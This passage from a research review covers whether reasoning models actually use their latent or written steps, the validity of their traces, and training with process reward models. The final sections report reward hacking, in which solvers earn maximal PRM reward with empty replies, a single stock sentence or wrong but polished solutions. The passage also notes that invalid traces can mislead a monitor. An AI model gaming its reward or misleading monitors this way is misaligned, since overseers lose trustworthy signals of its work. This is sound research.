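DLR, which represents its latent steps as codes from a fixed vocabulary, is the clearest case of a model whose steps match their labels but go unused. Wei, Jiang and colleagues note that intermediate reasoning can be recovered from these codes, as intended in training. Yet replacing or removing the codes barely changed DLR's accuracy, which was 53% with its own codes, 53% with another problem's codes, 52% with random codes and 51% with none. When the researchers left the codes in place but hid the question from the model at the answering stage, accuracy fell to 1%.

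Readable steps are also common in models that may use them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent step for a complete correct solution, allowing numbers from the question as inputs. They found one for 65% to 93% of correctly answered arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Even the best of five solutions taken at random from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time.

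Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. For Coconut with GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution this way for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The latent steps therefore follow the problem closely, but they caution that this doesn't prove the model uses those steps.

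In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but gave it the same learned filler tokens on every problem instead of feeding its hidden states back. With GPT-2, they could decode correct intermediate results from this control more often than from CODI, although CODI solved 41.8% of the arithmetic problems and the control solved 26.4%. On ProsQA, the control also reproduced the pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of search in Coconut. So both patterns can appear without latent steps that feed into one another.

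### Why four visual models ignored their labels

Viveiros and colleagues studied LVR, ILVR, LanteRn and Monet, four models that answer questions about pictures. Each was trained to produce latent steps resembling the oracle latents, which come from encoding a helper image. The helper image was usually a crop of the original picture. For a question about a small sign, it might show only the sign.

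The researchers then replaced the latent steps when the models answered. These are the accuracies in per cent on VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the models:

| Latent steps | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| From an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
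| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| Oracle latents | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

On the VisCoT test and two other benchmarks, no model did significantly better with its own latent steps than with every replacement. The VisCoT test had 3,000 questions, but the other two had only 265 and 191, so a loss of a few points could have gone undetected on them.

Even oracle latents helped by at most 4 points, and LVR did slightly better without latent steps. Poor latent steps therefore can't be the whole explanation.

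Viveiros and colleagues blame the labels. The model gains little by learning to use an encoded crop, because the crop contains nothing that isn't already in the full picture and encoding it loses some detail. To check this, they retrained LanteRn and compared it with a model that had filler tokens in place of latent steps. Both scored 79%, even though LanteRn received oracle latents, so the labels did not make the task easier.

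They next hid the relevant part of each picture but kept the helper image. A model trained this way scored 75% with oracle latents and 59% to 61% with uninformative replacements. The filler-token model scored 59%. So the same design can learn to use latent steps when they contain information needed for the answer. This experiment tests only whether the model can use good latent steps, since it could hardly produce them from a picture missing its key part.

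A second experiment used a more natural task. The model saw a shape like a Tetris piece and a rotated copy, and had to apply the same rotation to another shape by choosing one of four options. The helper image showed the result of a rotation, which is not visible in the question:

| Latent steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 0.86 |
| The model's own | 0.33 |
| From another example | 0.30 |
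| Noise | 0.26 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Filler-token model | 0.34 |

Guessing would give 0.25. The model clearly relied on oracle latents, but its own latents were no more useful than filler tokens. The helper image appears to show the third shape already rotated, so oracle latents may nearly reveal the answer. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn to use informative labels, but weaker evidence that such labels teach it to reason in several steps.

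### Bypass and collapse

The rotation model has a different problem from the original four. It can use a good latent step but can't produce one. Viveiros and colleagues link this to *latent collapse*, in which a model's latent steps become nearly the same for every problem.

Collapse was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Latent steps that LanteRn produced for different VisCoT questions had an average similarity of 0.98, while the oracle latents for those questions averaged 0.60. For LVR, the figures were 0.85 and 0.22. Monet was an exception, because its oracle latents were already very similar to one another (0.96).

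The researchers also ranked the oracle latents of 300 questions by their similarity to each latent step the model produced. The correct oracle latent was among the top ten no more than 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. In the rotation task, the rate was no better than chance.

Accumulated errors seem to be part of the cause. When LVR generated seven latent steps itself, the last had a similarity of 0.43 to its target, and this rose to about 0.48 when the first five or six steps were oracle latents. The improvement is small, so most of the error has other causes. The training loss is probably one of them, since squared error favours an average of the likely targets, and that average will be similar for many problems.

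Oracle latents help distinguish the two failures. If they raise accuracy a lot, the model can use latent steps, and the ones it produces are the problem. If they make no difference, producing better ones won't help until the model learns to use them. The four original models had both problems, so fixing collapse alone probably wouldn't have helped them much.

### Evidence that models use latent steps

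The best evidence of use comes from arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues removed the latent steps from several GPT-2 models, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Arithmetic | Steps removed | ProsQA | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Filler tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

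Without their latent steps, Coconut and CODI do much worse on arithmetic but almost no worse on ProsQA. The mixed-stage version of Coconut, which continued to be trained on examples from other stages, did better on arithmetic without its latent steps. It may have gone back to writing its steps out, as a similar model from Cui and colleagues did when given fewer latent steps. Mixed-stage Coconut's 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written steps.

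Removal could hurt for the wrong reasons, so Aswal and colleagues also did the reverse. They gave a model the wrong problem and then restored the hidden states that it had computed at certain positions for the right one. They measured how far this brought the output back:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{wrong}}}$$

$D$ measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those it gives for the right problem, using KL divergence. If $D$ is 4 with the wrong problem and 1 after restoring the states, recovery is 0.75.

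On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps gave the strongest recovery for both GPT-2 versions of Coconut and for CODI. The latent steps could override a question that called for a different answer, which is hard to explain if the model ignores them. On ProsQA, restoring them had no effect. With Llama, restoring them still worked well for CODI on arithmetic but hardly at all for Coconut, so how much a model uses its latent steps depends on the model and the training method as well as the task.

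Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a related experiment by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) on CODI. On three-step problems, the third and fifth latent steps stored the first two intermediate results, and replacing hidden states confirmed that the model needed those results.

Weaker evidence comes from *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which argues that latent steps are a causal part of the reasoning and that the early ones matter most. Removing all the latent steps changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing the whole sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while the same swap with written steps changed 95%.

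Small edits designed to favour the correct answer had larger effects, changing between 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. These edits show that latent steps can influence the answer, but not that they normally do, because an edit may work through a route that is usually inactive. Researchers have shown that this can happen in other networks, but they disagree about how common it is.

Aswal and colleagues found something similar on ProsQA. They identified the few directions in each latent step to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing these directions left accuracy unchanged, but greatly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the filler-token model more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that calling latent steps either "used" or "bypassed" is too simple, because influence is a matter of degree. That seems right, but influence that appears only under strong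 amplification probably contributes little to ordinary answers.

### When a model uses its labelled steps

The difference between arithmetic and ProsQA fits Viveiros and colleagues' explanation. A small model can't reliably do several calculations at once, so an intermediate result such as 7 helps. In ProsQA, the model can apparently find the answer from patterns in the question, and the labelled steps add little. A label therefore needs to supply something the model would struggle to work out without it.

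Even a useful label may not be enough, because the usual loss doesn't link the step term to the answer term. To link them, Wei, Jiang and colleagues designed CALR, which adds a second model that must predict the answer $y$ from the latent steps $z$ without seeing the question:

$$L_{\text{blind}} = -\log p(y \mid z)$$

For the apple problem, this second model can reach 14 only if the latent steps contain enough information to determine it. In the main version of CALR, the solver still receives the question when it answers, although training sometimes hides the question. Separate losses require the latent steps to encode the written solution.

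With a 4-billion-parameter model, CALR solved 63.8% of grade-school problems, compared with 37.8% for RoT and 81.2% for written steps. Swapping latent steps between problems cut CALR's accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the model could still see the right question. The model had produced the swapped steps itself, so the drop is unlikely to be due to unnatural replacements.

The timing of the answer label may matter too. Coconut normally trains on the final answer at every stage, which gives it many chances to learn to answer directly from the question. Cui and colleagues changed the early stages so that each latent step had to predict only the next written step, and kept examples from earlier stages in later training. With both changes, accuracy under noise on ProsQA fell to 4.4%, while either change alone left it above 93%. The model had become more dependent on its latent steps, but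 its normal accuracy dropped by about 4 points. The 4.4% is again far below guessing, so the noise probably disrupted the output as well.

Pretraining may also make a model more likely to bypass its latent steps, by giving it other ways to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite research in which models trained from scratch to use latent steps searched through ProsQA's possible paths, while fine-tuned models did not. It is unclear whether this holds for networks with more than two layers.

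A model may depend on its latent steps without using the labelled values as intended. CALR's latent steps could store the answer 14 alongside the 12 and the 7, and the solver could read off the 14. Exchanging all the steps would then lower accuracy just as much as if the solver used the labelled values. The researchers could decode 74% of the correct intermediate values from CALR's latent steps, compared with 7% of the values for other problems, but this shows only that the values are present, not that the solver uses them. A stricter test would replace only the 7 with a 9, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the model answers 18.

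## Written steps that match the labels without producing the answer

A model can produce an answer without using its written or latent steps, but written steps are easier to study because a program can read them. If a model has learned to imitate the log of a known algorithm, a program can check *trace validity*, which is whether every operation in a trace is legal under that algorithm. Researchers can then measure how often correct answers come with valid traces. They can also train models on the wrong traces and see whether the answers get worse.

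### Mazes with another maze's trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University did both, using A\* traces in Searchformer's format. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One set of 500,000 mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and another came from Searchformer's method, which places walls at random and allows loops.

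The Wilson mazes came in three versions. The first had only the correct paths, and the second added the A\* trace for each maze. The third shuffled the traces among the problems, so each trace described a search through an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. The final path was still correct for the maze in the question.

Their validator replays a trace line by line and keeps its own record of the frontier and the visited cells. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, visits a cell that isn't on the frontier, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found. In the small maze with a wall at (1, 1), the single line "create 1 1 c2 c1" would make the whole trace invalid. A final path counts as correct if it legally reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

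The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also make mazes without loops, while the drunkard's walk makes cave-like ones with loops:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
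| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than correct traces did, although the swapped-trace model never wrote a valid trace. On Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped-trace model scored 89.1% and the correct-trace model scored 56.2%. A second pair of models with different starting weights scored 86.8% and 64.9%, so the lead was not limited to one run. There was no answers-only model for these mazes, so it is unclear how much either kind of trace helped.

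Models trained on correct traces may have done worse because those traces are harder to write. They have to carry out a long search without an error, and many responses reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution. Across the five test sets, 31.1% of traces from the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces failed on a formatting error, compared with 4.5% from the one trained on swapped traces. The swapped-trace model can write any plausible search and then solve the maze from the maze's description.

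### When only some traces are wrong

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when all the traces were correct or all were swapped. They conclude that models benefit from the consistency of the traces, not their correctness.

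The dip could also have a more ordinary explanation. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to read the path off the trace, while one trained only on wrong traces can learn to ignore them and solve the maze directly. A mixed dataset requires both skills and offers fewer examples of each, which matters when data is scarce. Under either explanation, the dip suggests that models respond to whether a trace fits its maze, since mixing in wrong traces should make little difference to models that always ignore the content.

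### How often correct answers have valid traces

When the correct-trace model solved a maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time for Wilson mazes and 81.1% of the time for Searchformer-style mazes. Validity also fell on longer searches. A model trained on Wilson mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those correct answers had valid traces.

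Trace validity is a very strict measure, since one illegal operation invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 2,500 tokens contains about 500 operations. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 39% of these traces will be invalid (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), even though nearly all of their content is right. The share of valid traces will therefore fall as traces get longer, even if the model follows the algorithm equally well at every step.

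Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, looked more closely at what was wrong with invalid traces. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained models with 124 million parameters on correct traces with up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace, but on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did.

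Those 31.6% are 750 traces. The checker could not parse 352 of them, and in another 377 a step used the wrong quantity. In 353 of the 377, the mistake could not change the answer, because the wrong quantity led to the right value or because a later step multiplied the error by zero. It is as if the person in the apple problem had also eaten 5 pears, and the model subtracted the pears from the 12 apples. Coincidences are common in iGSM because its arithmetic wraps around after 22.

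These traces are wrong as derivations, but they suggest that the model used its steps. If it had worked out the answers separately, it would also have reached correct answers after mistakes that should have changed the result. The traces are still misleading to someone monitoring the model, because more than half of the invalid ones passed every check that didn't compare them with the problem.

Models also learn from their labels which steps to include. iGSM's creators had taken their models' short solutions as a sign of planning, because the solutions computed only what the question needed. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces also computed only what was needed. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. About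 38% of the problems contained nothing unnecessary to compute, so the new model left out very little.

### Reinforcement learning and validity

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their maze models further with reinforcement learning, using a reward based only on the final path. The accuracy of the Wilson model with correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its trace validity stayed at about 98%. The Searchformer-style model improved much more, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped-trace models reached 99.5% and 98.5% on their own kinds of maze, still without producing a valid trace.

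Most of the Searchformer-style model's new errors were visits to cells that weren't on the frontier. Across all test sets, the share of traces with this as their first error rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have learned to skip "create" lines that it didn't need. The resulting trace is illegal under A\*, though it could still record a useful search. Outcome labels didn't reward keeping the omitted lines, so the model gradually followed the format from the earlier step labels less closely.

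After reinforcement learning, the model with three quarters of its traces swapped also overtook the one with a quarter swapped, rising from 60.0% to 91.2% accuracy while the other reached 82.5%. Trace validity among the three-quarters model's correct answers fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

### Extra computation or useful content

The swapped traces show that a model can gain a lot from traces unrelated to the problem. One possible reason is that writing a trace gives the model extra computation, because it processes the maze again with every token. Another is that predicting A\* traces teaches the model general facts about mazes, such as which coordinates are neighbours, even when each trace is paired with the wrong maze. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that a trace works like an addition to the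 prompt that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. A comparison with meaningless filler text of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the maze study did not include one.

If the extra computation adapts to difficulty, harder mazes should produce longer traces. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's trace lengths closely followed those of A\*, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. The model also solved only 5 of 100 trivial problems with no maze between start and goal, often writing until it ran out of space. So a long trace is a poor sign that a problem is hard outside familiar mazes.

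These results don't show that a model trained on correct traces makes no use of them. Two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. The model trained on correct traces may derive its path from the trace, while the one trained on swapped traces computes the path directly. To test this, researchers would have to change the trace while the model writes and see whether the path changes, as they do with latent steps.

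The same group's iGSM experiment produced a very different result from the mazes. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on swapped traces, on no traces, and on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the first few sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Always answering zero would score about 15%:

| Training traces | 1–15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
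|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The 81.7% accuracy for swapped traces comes mostly from short problems, and the model with no traces did better. The extra tokens didn't help on this task, while correct content raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8% on problems with 15 operations. The scrambled traces were never valid either, but the model could still do real calculations in the readable part, so zero validity means something different for scrambled traces than for swapped ones.

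Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much work the model must do in sequence. A longer iGSM problem needs more calculations that each depend on the last, while an unfamiliar maze only changes the layout of a grid of the same size. They cite earlier work in which filler tokens could replace written reasoning with little loss on a task the model could do in parallel, but not on tasks that required sequential steps. This seems the most likely explanation, though no one has tested it directly on mazes.

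### Pretrained models

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and A\* traces in English sentences. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
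| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

These preliminary results give little reason to think that swapped traces help large pretrained models. Fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model, but training on answers alone improved it as much or more on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct traces helped considerably on depth-first mazes, where swapped ones did not. Valmeekam and colleagues say the results are largely consistent with their main ones because the model did much better with swapped traces than before fine-tuning.

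Another follow-up, by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested question answering. Each trace named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact from a passage. The wrong traces had the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, followed by the correct answer. CoTemp asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI consists of simple reasoning puzzles. Accuracy is in per cent:

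| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training on answers alone beat correct traces in five. If traces barely help on a task, we can't use that task to learn which part of a trace is helpful. The wrong traces may also not have been consistently wrong. On CoTemp and MARCO, models trained on them still quoted the right fact 44% to 75% of the time, so either some training traces contained the right fact or the scoring was lenient.

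Kambhampati and colleagues argue from results like these that people should not judge whether to trust an answer by reading the trace. They accept that traces may sometimes have a sensible meaning, but think this could be an accident of the training data. Puduppully and colleagues discuss a counterargument from Emmons and colleagues (2025), who argue that the content of the trace has to matter when a task is too long for a model to do without writing its steps. Emmons and colleagues also found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The iGSM results support the claim that the trace's content matters, but they also show the limit of this argument, since a model can depend on a trace that contains mistakes.

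### Training a solver to please a PRM

Rewarding only the answer does not constrain the steps, so an obvious alternative is to reward each step with a PRM. DeepSeek tried this while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was right. It also warned that a solver learns to exploit a PRM's scores (*reward hacking*) and that retraining the PRM to prevent this takes extra resources. It still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions.

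Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the reward hacking on the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. It normally credits step $t$ with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards (often giving later ones less weight):

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

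Suppose a PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, and the solver begins the apple problem with two remarks about its plan before making the usual mistake:

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First find the total" | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| "Then subtract and double" | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 12 − 5 = 8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
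| 8 × 2 = 16 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With the sum, training encourages the planning remarks and discourages all the calculations, including the correct one. The solver can therefore earn more by planning and never calculating, which is what Cheng and colleagues observed. With the minimum, none of the steps gains from a response that contains a serious mistake. (Actual training also subtracts a baseline from these values, based on other responses to the same problem.)

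Summing step scores also rewards length. Ten planning remarks that score 0.9 each total 9, while a correct three-step solution that scores 0.8 per step totals 2.4. Taking the minimum step score instead removes the reward for length, but the planning remarks still score higher, at 0.9 to 0.8, even though they solve nothing.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three solvers on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at around step 25. With the minimum, it worked for much longer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

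| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Answer check | 43.8 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| PRM, minimum | 45.6 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| PRM, minimum, with answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and it reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three solvers. The 53.3% overstates the advantage, because most of the lead comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Without that benchmark, that solver's scores under the three rewards are within a point of one another.

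The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually led to reward hacking. In one run that used the minimum, the solver began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give an empty response, at about training step 270. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it does not penalize such a reply. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented reward hacking during the runs in the table.

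Answer checks can fail too. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores and kept the answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The solver began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

### Later results on reward hacking

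A solver rewarded by its lowest step score can still earn full reward without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on problems from AIME 2024, with the lowest step score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The solver had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

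Trained with a Skywork PRM, which predicts success and scores the whole solution at the last step, the solver learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded responses to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The solver had averaged 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. Such a small solver had little chance of raising its reward by solving AIME problems correctly, which probably made exploitation more likely than in Cheng and colleagues' work.

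The two failures have different causes. The Skywork PRM mispredicted whether the solutions would succeed, so better labels might have helped. The Qwen PRM's score was arguably right, because the solver's one sentence contains no error. PRM800K's rules would make that sentence a neutral step, and PRMs trained on that dataset often count neutral steps as correct. Even perfect labels for individual steps would not remove this loophole, because they don't indicate whether the solution is complete.

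The collapse that Gadetsky and colleagues saw with a human-label PRM also ended in empty or nonsensical responses. The solver also exploited the PRM they trained without correctness labels, though much later in training, by writing a single step and stopping.

*PAPO* (2026) describes another form of reward hacking in a small case study. On the harder problems, a solver trained on PRM scores wrote responses two to three times as long. When it got stuck, it switched to memorised material that scored well and confidently answered a different problem.

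*PAPO* addresses this by rewarding correct answers separately and comparing reasoning quality only among responses that got the answer right. An empty response then gets no reward for its harmless wording, and a correct answer with poor reasoning is rewarded less than one with good reasoning. But the comparison needs an answer key and at least two correct responses to the same problem. Only about 30% of problems met that condition at the start of training, rising to 70% as the solver improved. The step scores therefore have no effect on problems the solver can't yet solve, where help locating errors would be most useful.
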